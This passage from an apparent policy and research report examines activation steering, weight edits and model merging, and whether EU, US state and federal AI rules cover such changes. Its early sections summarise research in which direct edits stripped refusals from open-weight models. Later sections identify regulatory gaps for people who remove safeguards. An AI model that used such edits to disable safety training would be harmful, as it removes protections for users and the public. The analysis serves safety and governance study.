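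*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to map these effects. The researchers raise the strength of one behaviour's vector in steps, score every other behaviour at each step and fit a line to each behaviour's scores. The slope of each line shows how much steering the one behaviour affects the other. A developer can use a table of all the slopes to decide which effects to check. For 20 behaviours, the table would have 400 entries. The researchers have to find the usable range of strengths first, because too much steering produces broken text whose scores mean little.

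Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a model's safety with and without the vector, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. They also tried including harmful prompts in the examples used to make the vector. Early results suggest that this preserves more refusals and still gives the intended benefit.

### Direct edits and later training

People can also use direct edits to undo safety training on purpose. Glass and colleagues found that such edits cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent across five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A separate, harmless edit shortened the models' average answer to a set of questions from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

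Glass and colleagues then trained the edited models further on ordinary data, as a later user might.

| | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Average answer, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

About one in a thousand fine-tuning examples was a refusal, and that was enough to bring back much of the lost behaviour. The reinforcement learning run used different data and settings, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't show that one kind of training preserves edits better than the other. Individual models also differed widely from the averages. After fine-tuning, three models kept their short answers, while the other two models' answers returned most or all of the way to their original length.

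Refusals recovered even though later training reversed only about 0.4 percent of the edit on average, so the models must have learned to refuse in some other way. An investigator who compared a model's weights with the original's could therefore find clear signs of an edit in a model that again refuses most harmful requests. Those signs would be a poor guide to how the model now behaves. Testing the edited model once isn't enough either, because further fine-tuning may change the result.

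### Drawing out an ability and adding one

Turner and colleagues suspect that models have abilities nobody yet knows how to bring out, which they call an "elicitation overhang". Tests of a parent model can reveal only abilities it already has. If a vector adds an ability instead of bringing out an existing one, those tests would miss it, which weakens the argument that regulating the parent model is enough.

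A vector is probably too small to add much to a model. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, as much as five or six pages of plain text, and the same vector is used for every question. A course in mathematics wouldn't fit in that space. When a vector produces a large gain in a broad skill, most of what the skill requires was probably in the model already.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested how much steering vectors can do. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer and left all the original weights unchanged. These vectors required training, but they show what very well-chosen vectors could achieve. The scores below are percentages on school mathematics problems.

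| Model | Before | Vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models already had the reasoning skills and that training only amplifies them. This is partly circular, because they assume from the start that a vector can amplify a model's existing features but can't create new ones. The training rewarded an answer only if the model put it in a marked box. If the tests were scored the same way, some of the second model's large gain may have come from learning the format. The third model had already been trained to follow instructions, so its rise from 66 to 87 percent is better evidence of hidden ability.

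*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers calculated one vector for this behaviour from a reasoning model and another from its base model. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had that effect on the base model. The base model had a suitable direction among its activations but lacked whatever turns that direction into backtracking, which reasoning training apparently supplied.

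*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a way to separate the ability to carry out reasoning steps from knowing when to use them. A base model writes the answer, while signals from a reasoning model determine when to add vectors for particular steps. Matching the reasoning model's performance would suggest that the base model could already carry out the steps and that training mainly taught it when to use them. The vectors are also trained, however, so success would not show that a vector averaged from a few examples could do the same.

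Knowledge editing more clearly adds something to a model, because an editor can insert a fact the model never learned. But a user could type the same fact into the prompt. The edit makes the fact permanent and saves the user from having to know it. The gain in ability is modest unless the missing fact was the only obstacle to something dangerous.

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge or skill, but it can greatly increase what users get from the model by letting them use abilities the refusals blocked. Developers who remove refusals to test a model before release should therefore try steering as well as prompting.

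### Who can steer or edit a model

Anyone who has a model's weights can steer or edit it, but customers of a closed model can steer it only if the provider offers them a control, such as a slider for politeness.

A provider can also steer a model without telling anyone. Steering vectors are so small that a provider could store thousands of them and add a different one for each customer while using the same weights. Xiong and colleagues cite this flexibility as one reason steering appeals to companies that serve many kinds of users. Using different vectors also makes testing harder, because results for the unsteered model may not hold for any version customers use.

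A provider that offers a slider can limit the steering strength and test the model at both ends of the range before release. The provider has much less protection if customers can supply their own vectors, because it can't test them all in advance and one that looks harmless may weaken refusals.

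## Whether the EU AI Act reaches these changes

The AI Act covers a company that merges, extrapolates or steers its own general-purpose model. It is much less clear whether the Act covers anyone else who changes the model in these ways. The Commission mainly judges outsiders by how much compute they use, and these changes use almost none. It has reserved the option of judging a change by its effects instead, but hasn't explained how it would do that for a change made without training.

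### Which rules apply

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who must comply when somebody modifies a general-purpose model. The answer has to come from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission approved their content on 18 July 2025, when they were still formally a draft. The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives that date and, as of May 2026, listed no revision.

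Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026. One may refer to their formal adoption, but the firm describes the 2025 compute criterion, so neither date is good evidence of new rules.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so they are the best available indication of what it will do.

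### The test behind the one-third criterion

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third criterion is an indication of such a change, not the test itself, so a merge that used almost no compute could in principle make somebody a provider.

The European Commission hasn't been consistent about when a modifier becomes a provider. Its *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when the modifier uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only this page would conclude that merging models could never make it a provider. A longer list of questions and answers on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk again puts the significant change first and calls the one-third figure indicative. That version deserves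 more weight because it matches the guidelines.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) write as compliance professionals who have to advise companies. They think changes other than heavy retraining could qualify, but leave open whether a change that uses little compute alters anyone's duties. They suggest that a cautious company would document every adaptation. A more pragmatic company would assume it had duties only if it had passed the compute limit or clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risk, but it would need a stronger justification if a regulator challenged it.

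Even a test of effects can miss the removal of a model's refusals, because this leaves the model's generality and capabilities much the same. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, though, removing safeguards could be a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission says safeguards don't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, so a modifier might argue that removing them doesn't change the risk either. That argument looks weak, because the Commission describes a model with good safeguards as still presenting "(acceptable) systemic risk", which implies that the amount of risk can vary within the class.

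The argument is much stronger for a less capable model. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model has no such capabilities, removing its refusals changes none of the three things in the test, so the person who removed them would apparently not become a provider, however harmful the result.

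### Why a third, and what happens when there is no data

The European Commission gives three reasons for the figure. It expects a change this large to matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which would justify requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. And if the original model posed systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a change would affect the risk.

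The limit is a fraction because modifications, in the Commission's words, "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". Training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally.

This reasoning doesn't work for merging. Training takes about 6PD operations for a model with P parameters and D training tokens, so a third is 2PD. Averaging two models takes 3P. The merge therefore exceeds the limit only if:

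3P > 2PD, or D < 1.5

The size of the model cancels out, because the compute for merging and the compute for training are both proportional to the number of weights. Merging two models would make somebody a provider under this criterion only if the original had been trained on fewer than 1.5 tokens. Averaging k models takes 2k − 1 operations per weight, so a modifier would have to average about 15 trillion models to reach the limit for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

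Under the Commission's fallback, modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The model in the earlier example has 70 billion parameters and was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who knows that figure can fine-tune the model on 5 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, while one who can't estimate it reaches the limit at about 79 billion. Averaging two models takes less than a hundred-billionth of the compute needed to reach the lower limit.

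If the Commission nevertheless decided that a merge was a significant change, the modifier would have to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but only for the modification. Averaging a French-language model with a fiction model uses no new data, so the summary would be empty.

The modifier could instead list the parent models and link to their summaries, but those summaries may not exist. Whoever made the French fine-tune probably used well under a third of the original model's training compute and so never had to write one. Text that the French model had memorised could pass into the merged model without appearing in any summary.

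Steering and editing raise similar questions. A company may use hundreds of polite and rude answers to calculate a steering vector without training the model on them. For a direct edit, the data may be a single sentence, such as one about a museum director. In all these cases, the technical documentation is more useful because it could name the parent models, describe the method and its settings, and report how the resulting model performed on tests of ability and refusals.

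### Three counts of compute

The guidelines use three counts, which give very different results for the same merge. The table applies them to a merge in which an outsider averaged two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Count | What it includes | What it helps to decide | Result for the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that updates weights | Operations that contribute directly to the model's weights | Whether the model is general-purpose (10^23 FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^11 on a literal reading, 6.3 × 10^24 if the base's training counts |
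| Cumulative compute | Everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the training of any merged weights | Whether the law presumes systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^24 or 1.26 × 10^25 |
| Compute of the modification | What the modifier used to change the model | Whether the modifier becomes a provider (a third of the original compute) | 2.1 × 10^11, against a limit of 2.1 × 10^24 |

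Under the literal reading in the first row, a capable language model would fall below 10^23 FLOP as soon as somebody merged it with another, which is absurd. The Commission says to add the parents' compute only where it explains the cumulative count. For a model below the systemic-risk class, it counts only compute that directly updates the weights, which on this reading is the averaging alone. The Commission can avoid the absurd result because a model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

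The more important ambiguity is in the last row, where it is unclear whether the compute of a merge includes the training of the model merged in. Suppose two companies separately train models A and B with equal compute, and an outsider merges B into A. If only the averaging counts, the compute of the modification is negligible. If the training of B also counts, the modification used 100 percent of the original compute, which is three times the limit, and the outsider becomes a provider.

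The narrower reading is more natural, because the criterion concerns compute used "for the modification" and B's developer trained B for some other purpose. Still, the Commission asks for the compute used to train merged weights to count toward the model's total, and it doesn't say whether that compute also counts toward the modifier's share. The guidelines' cross-reference for "training compute" leads to a paragraph on enforcement dates, but the definition is in the annex.

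### A developer that merges its own models

The rules are clearest for the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after starting its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. It mentions merging as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk after the merge and keep its documentation up to date.

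The European Commission explains on the Service Desk that developers constantly make small changes and that nobody yet knows how to tell which ones matter. For legal certainty, it therefore treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. This settles the question that the outside experts Pacchiardi and colleagues used to introduce their study, which was what a provider would have to change in its own model before the result should legally count as a new one.

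Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the rule treats a merged version of such a model as the same model, a company could merge two fine-tunes of it in December 2026, release the result under a new name and still have eight months to comply. The Commission acknowledges that the transitional period can apply to a release made now.

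A merge of two separate pre-training runs is harder to classify, because the resulting model doesn't come from a single run. The company is its provider in any case, but the compute of the two runs is added together. If each run used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, although it didn't have to for either of the original models.

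### A merge by somebody else

Suppose a small company downloads two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model, averages them and sells the result. If the company is a downstream modifier, it has no duties for the model unless the merge caused a significant change.

But the company might also be a provider in its own right. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. The annex to the guidelines refers to a model "created by combining model weights". If the company has created a model, the amount of compute used for the modification is irrelevant. The Commission doesn't say when a merge creates a new model rather than modifying an existing one.

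Treating the company as a modifier makes more sense for two fine-tunes of one base model, which is recognisably the original, than for two models that different companies trained separately. Either of those could be the original, so it is not obvious which one the one-third criterion should be measured against.

The choice could produce a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk but for which nobody is responsible. A merged model can exceed 10^25 FLOP on the cumulative count while the person who made it stays far below the one-third limit. The Act places the duties for such a model on its provider, and the merged model would have no provider. The parents' providers remain responsible only for their own models.

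An individual who merges models as a hobby may be outside the rules, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. The European Commission says that uploading a model to a public repository can count, and that the provider is then the person who developed and uploaded the model, not the company that runs the repository. The Commission doesn't say how much commercial activity an uploader must have. The Act may therefore create no duties for the anonymous individual who merged two companies' models, and it creates no provider duties for the company that runs the repository.

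### Counting a shared base once or twice

The two fine-tunes share a base that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning added very little. The cumulative total for their merge is therefore about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the base is counted once. Counting it twice gives about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission tells providers to include the compute "used to train the combined model weights". This could mean adding up each parent model's total, which would count a shared base model twice. A practical advantage of this reading is that nobody has to know whether the parents are related.

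Counting the base once is the better reading. The Act refers to the amount of computation used for a model's training, and in this case nobody performed 1.26 × 10^25 operations. Counting it twice would also double the total when somebody averages a model with an exact copy of itself, even though the weights would not change. If one provider made both fine-tunes, the Commission regards them as the same model, so it would be strange to count that model's pre-training twice.

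For models that companies trained separately, the sum of their training compute accurately records the compute used, because both runs happened, but it can greatly overstate what the merged model can do. A company could contest the classification by presenting the merged model's test results.

### Whether the search for a merge counts

The Commission doesn't count compute spent on "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations. But tests used to pick the best of many candidate merges aren't purely diagnostic, since the developer would probably have ended up with a worse model without them.

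The Commission's treatment of synthetic data supports counting the compute used to test merges. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10. By the same reasoning, a provider who tests 1,000 merges to find one good one should count the compute for all 1,000 tests.

However, the Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If an engineer reads the scores and picks a mixing ratio, the compute used for the search might be excluded. If an evolutionary algorithm picks it, as in the Japanese mathematics experiment, the compute wouldn't be excluded. It makes little sense for the compute total to depend on whether a person or an algorithm reads the scores.

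In practice the answer will rarely matter. The earlier example, a search through 1,000 merges of the 70-billion-parameter model, would need 15,000 times as much compute to reach a third of the original model's. Counting the search's compute could change the outcome only for a model whose total was already very close to a threshold.

### Extrapolation

Extrapolation raises fewer counting problems. The later version of the model was trained from the earlier one, so its compute total already includes the earlier version's training. A provider that extrapolates its own model is still responsible for the same model. But it doesn't have to count training that extrapolation allowed it to skip, so a model could stay below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed.

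An outsider who extrapolates the 70-billion-parameter model needs one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP in total, the same as for the merge. As with the merge, whether the outsider becomes a provider depends on the effects of the change. In the experiments on preference training, extrapolation made answers more appealing but improved knowledge and reasoning only slightly, so most such changes would probably not be significant.

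### Steering, and the experts' list of alterations

Pacchiardi and colleagues sorted changes by whether they alter the model. The views are theirs and not the Commission's.

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cannot substantially change behaviour | A new file format, different chips, faster calculations with identical results |
| Happens in the system around the model | Better prompts, tools, activation steering |
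| Alters the model | Fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning, pruning (removing parts of a model), quantisation (storing weights less precisely) |

The experts class steering as a sampling method, meaning a way to get answers out of a model, and say that such methods "do not directly modify the underlying model", although they may improve its performance. Their list of these methods doesn't include merging, but they say the list isn't exhaustive, so the omission doesn't mean they think merging leaves a model unchanged.

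Their distinction between steering and fine-tuning is hard to defend. They count prefix tuning as fine-tuning, although it inserts trained vectors at certain layers and leaves the original weights alone. Steering does the same, except that its vectors are usually calculated without training. They also count BitFit, which trains only a model's biases, and adding a steering vector at every token has the same effect as changing a bias. Two companies could therefore run models that give identical answers, yet only the company that trained its vector would count as having altered the model.

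They are more helpful on quantisation. They accept that it alters a model, but consider the compute used an unsuitable measure of how much, and would measure the strength of the quantisation instead. A regulator could take the same approach to merging by measuring the mixing ratio, and to steering by measuring the size of the vector. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict a reliable upper limit on how much an alteration can change a model's behaviour. This is a problem for the Commission, whose rules partly assume that original providers can foresee the effects of smaller changes.

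If the original provider steers its own model, the classification matters little, because the provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including its use. If a customer supplies the vector through the provider's servers, the Commission would decide case by case whose modification it is. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the provider would normally remain responsible.

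A company that downloads a model and steers it on its own machines probably doesn't become the model's provider. It may still have duties for the AI system it builds, which is the finished product that contains the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider. For example, a company that steered an open-weight model to rank job applicants could have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 amendments postponed those requirements for systems used in employment to 2 December 2027.

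These rules depend on what a system is for, so they would not cover a general chatbot merely because a vector had made it more willing to explain how to build a weapon.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on compute if the model is about as capable as the most advanced ones or has a comparable impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

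Designation suits a merged model that turns out to be much stronger than its parents. If the merged model matched the most advanced models and its parents didn't, that would also be a significant change in capabilities. The person who made it would then be a provider if they had placed it on the market, and the Commission could address the designation to them.

Designation by the Commission suits other dangerous merges less well. The standard for the most advanced models rises as the field progresses, so a merge can be dangerous in one subject and still fall well below it. Removing a model's refusals usually leaves its capabilities unchanged, so it doesn't bring the model closer to that standard. Someone also has to notice the model first, because providers below 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify the Commission unless it has already designated their model. By then, people may have been downloading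 the merge for months.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information about its use, and must not charge for access. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

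The open-source exemption removes the wrong duties for an open merge. The provider no longer has to write the documentation, which could have named the parent models and described the merging method. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but a merge uses no new data for either to cover. The Commission requires the published information on use to include the model's capabilities and limitations, but not where the model came from.

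The European Commission doesn't accept a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission once a product exceeds a set number of users. If one parent model has such a licence and its terms carry over, the merged model can't qualify for the open-source exemption. Whoever made it would then have to produce the full documentation, assuming they count as a provider.

The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety. A developer could therefore forbid certain dangerous uses of a model and of anything people make from it, and keep the exemption. If the developer can find a modifier who breaks those terms, it has a claim against them.

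### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks and order it to recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can also evaluate unreleased models.

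According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office formally began this work on 24 August, when it sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In September a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

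CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the AI Office's plan to continue technical discussions with companies and use formal powers if the discussions aren't enough. This works for a developer with a legal department, which the Office can ask about what it has merged or steered. The Commission has said that companies that haven't signed the voluntary code of practice may get more requests, including about modifications.

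Enforcement of the Act works badly when a large number of small developers modify models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, while public repositories hold millions of models. Recalling a model also does little once people have copied its weights.

Draft rules would at least give the Commission plenty of time to pursue a modifier it identified late. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

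### What a court or a revision would have to decide

The Commission can revise the guidelines when practical experience or new technology makes it necessary, and could settle several of these questions without a new law. It could say that a shared base counts once and that tests used to select a merge count towards the total. It could also say whether the one-third criterion includes the training of the merged-in model, and which parent is the original.

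A more important revision would be to explain what counts as a significant change when the compute is negligible. The Commission could adopt one of the experts' measures of behaviour, or list cases that it presumes to be significant, such as a merge with a model that has no safeguards. It would have to specify who tests the model and what a modifier should publish in place of an empty data summary. It could also decide that a vector a company stores and loads every time it runs the model is a modification, even if the company has not written it into the weights.

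Some questions depend on the Act's wording, so only the Court can settle them for good. It might have to decide whether somebody who averages two models "develops" a model, when a free upload is commercial, and whether systemic risk can change while capabilities stay the same. It can rule only when a case reaches it, such as a company's challenge to a fine or a designation. The Court couldn't easily extend the rules to people who remove refusals from less advanced models, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to cover these people as providers.

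## Whether American, Korean and Chinese rules reach these changes

The California and New York laws place their duties on whoever trained a very large model. Someone who merges, extrapolates, edits or steers another company's open-weight model almost certainly has no duties under either law. Several federal proposals could change that, but Congress has passed none of them. South Korean and Chinese rules depend less on who trained the model and more on who offers the finished product.

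### Who has "trained" a model in California

SB 53 defines frontier models and frontier developers separately, and the California Department of Technology, which must review the definitions, publishes both on its website. A frontier model is a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it.

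The phrase "other material modifications" seems broad enough to include merging, but even the widest reading by a court would barely change the total, because the clause only adds the compute used for the modification. Averaging two models with 70 billion parameters adds 2.1 × 10^11 operations. Finding a steering vector for such a model from 1,000 examples of 100 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^16, or about one seven-billionth of the threshold.

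Compute inherited from the original model matters more. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and an outsider merges a fine-tuned version back into it. The result is probably a frontier model, because the definition counts the original training run no matter who paid for it. The outsider still isn't a frontier developer. The Act doesn't define training, and averaging weights isn't training in the ordinary sense. Even if a court decided that it was, the company, not the outsider, used the 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

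A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the definition of a developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those include the original training run. Then anyone who makes a small change to the model would have its total compute counted as their own. I don't expect this argument to succeed.

The definition refers to compute that "the person has used", and under the wider reading every hobbyist who fine-tunes such a model would count as a frontier developer.

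The answer is less certain for a company that merges its own models. If it trained two models separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, neither is a frontier model. The merged model reaches 1.2 × 10^26 operations if both training runs count, and the company did use all of that compute. But the statute refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, and has no rule for adding two runs together.

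California's *SB 53* requires a developer already above the threshold to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. This is close to judging a modification by its effects, except that the company chooses the test. A steering vector that removed most of a model's refusals would require a new report if the company's criteria covered refusals, but might not if they covered only scores on ability tests.

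California may soon reconsider the definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years.

The Department has to favour definitions that are simple, can be verified by outsiders, and let people know before they train or deploy a model whether the law applies to them. This makes it hard to recommend a test based on a merge's effects, because nobody knows the effects until the merge exists. A rule covering anyone who publishes an altered copy of a frontier model would be simpler, and people would know in advance that it applied, but it would also cover the French storytelling model.

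### New York's abandoned rule on distillation

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so its territorial scope includes a merged model made elsewhere and run in New York. But the Act again defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and the person who merged the models has not trained one.

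The original Act went further by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amendments removed this rule and the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. They also replaced a test based on a developer's compute spending with California's revenue limit of $500 million.

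At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. A company that used 8 × 10^24 operations to distill a frontier model into a smaller one would therefore have met the original definition, but it doesn't meet the amended one, which requires more than 10^26.

The distillation rule would not have covered a merge, because it applied only when a developer trained a smaller model and spent more than $5 million on it. But it was New York's only attempt to regulate a model because of the model it came from, and lawmakers could have extended it to merges more easily than they can extend a compute count.

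Illinois, like California and New York, has enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws impose duties only on developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have imposed them on compute providers and auditors.

### SB 1047 made the original developer responsible

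SB 1047 dealt with modified models directly. The law firm Pillsbury gives its definition of a "covered model derivative", which included:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a covered model that somebody had fine-tuned
- a copy combined with other software

A merge, an extrapolation or a direct edit of a covered model fits the second item, because none of them trains the model on new data. Steering fits the definition whether or not a court finds that the vector modifies the model. If the vector counts as a modification, the second item applies; otherwise, the steered model is an unmodified copy running with extra software.

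The California Legislature's *SB 1047* followed the parent-model argument by placing its duties on the developer, including for derivatives. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or enable a critical harm such as mass casualties. Someone who modified a model did not become responsible just because the result counted as a derivative.

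Under the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model did not become a developer and had no obligations, and no agency could change that figure. Only the compute that a person used themselves counted towards the limit, because an open-weight model may already contain an unknown amount of other people's fine-tuning. Averaging two models would have cost a few dollars at most, far below the limit.

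Earlier versions of the bill required more of the original developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after third-party experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A later analysis by the California State Assembly gives a definition of post-training modification that covers changing a model's capabilities "by any means".

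No developer could pass such a test if it were applied literally, because an outsider can always make a dangerous combination by adding a dangerous model to a harmless one. A fairer test would compare the combination with what the dangerous model could already do alone, and the harmless model's developer would be responsible only for the difference. The later standard of unreasonable risk allows that comparison.

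President Biden's revoked executive order used a similar idea to define the model itself. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at dangerous tasks. That definition would include dangerous abilities that merging or steering could easily bring out, though the original company would again be the one required to report them.

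### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

All four federal texts discussed here are proposals. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has detailed definitions, but Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

The July bill copies California's threshold and most of its wording, but replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting users fine-tune the model.

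These clauses are inconsistent. The threshold clause adds up the compute used for substantial modifications, yet publishing a model's weights uses no training compute. On a literal reading, a merge isn't a substantial modification, because it changes the model and not how its developer deploys it. A slider that lets customers make the model more polite could be one, because it is a new feature. The difference matters because developers would have to publish information before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the bill summary by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026).

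A developer might still have to report a merge as a new model. The bill would also give the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria could include fewer refusals or an increase in a dangerous ability, although they would have to fit a definition about deployment.

The definition of a model weight causes a smaller problem. It covers a number in a frontier model that "is adjusted through training". Writing a steering vector into a model as new biases adds numbers that training never adjusted. Under the bill, unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident. If an intruder added a steering vector to a company's software, the company could argue that the weights were unchanged and that this part of the definition of a critical safety incident didn't apply.

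For outsiders, the bill has the same limit as California's law, because a frontier developer must have "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The bill's test for a large developer counts spending on "modification" as well as training, so a firm could meet that test by spending $1 billion over three years adapting other companies' models. It would still not be a frontier developer if it had trained no frontier model of its own.

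The original developer would bear more responsibility. The bill defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment. A company that published its weights could hardly claim that later merging was unrelated to its release, but it would be responsible for assessing such merges only as far as it could foresee them.

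Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency when setting the threshold, but if those improvements made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

### The other federal proposals

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. For training-free changes, the most important detail is when a changed version needs its own approval. If every change counted, a provider that steers the same model differently for a thousand customers might need a thousand approvals. But a company could get approval for a cautious model and then remove its refusals if changes never needed new approval. A workable rule would need something like the Commission's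 "significant change" standard, with examples.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would also work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. If a company merged two of its models, an evaluator could test the result, however little compute the merge took.

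The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs used to develop a model. A limit on capabilities would apply to gains from merging as well as from training, provided that somebody measured them, but a limit on inputs such as compute would miss a merge.

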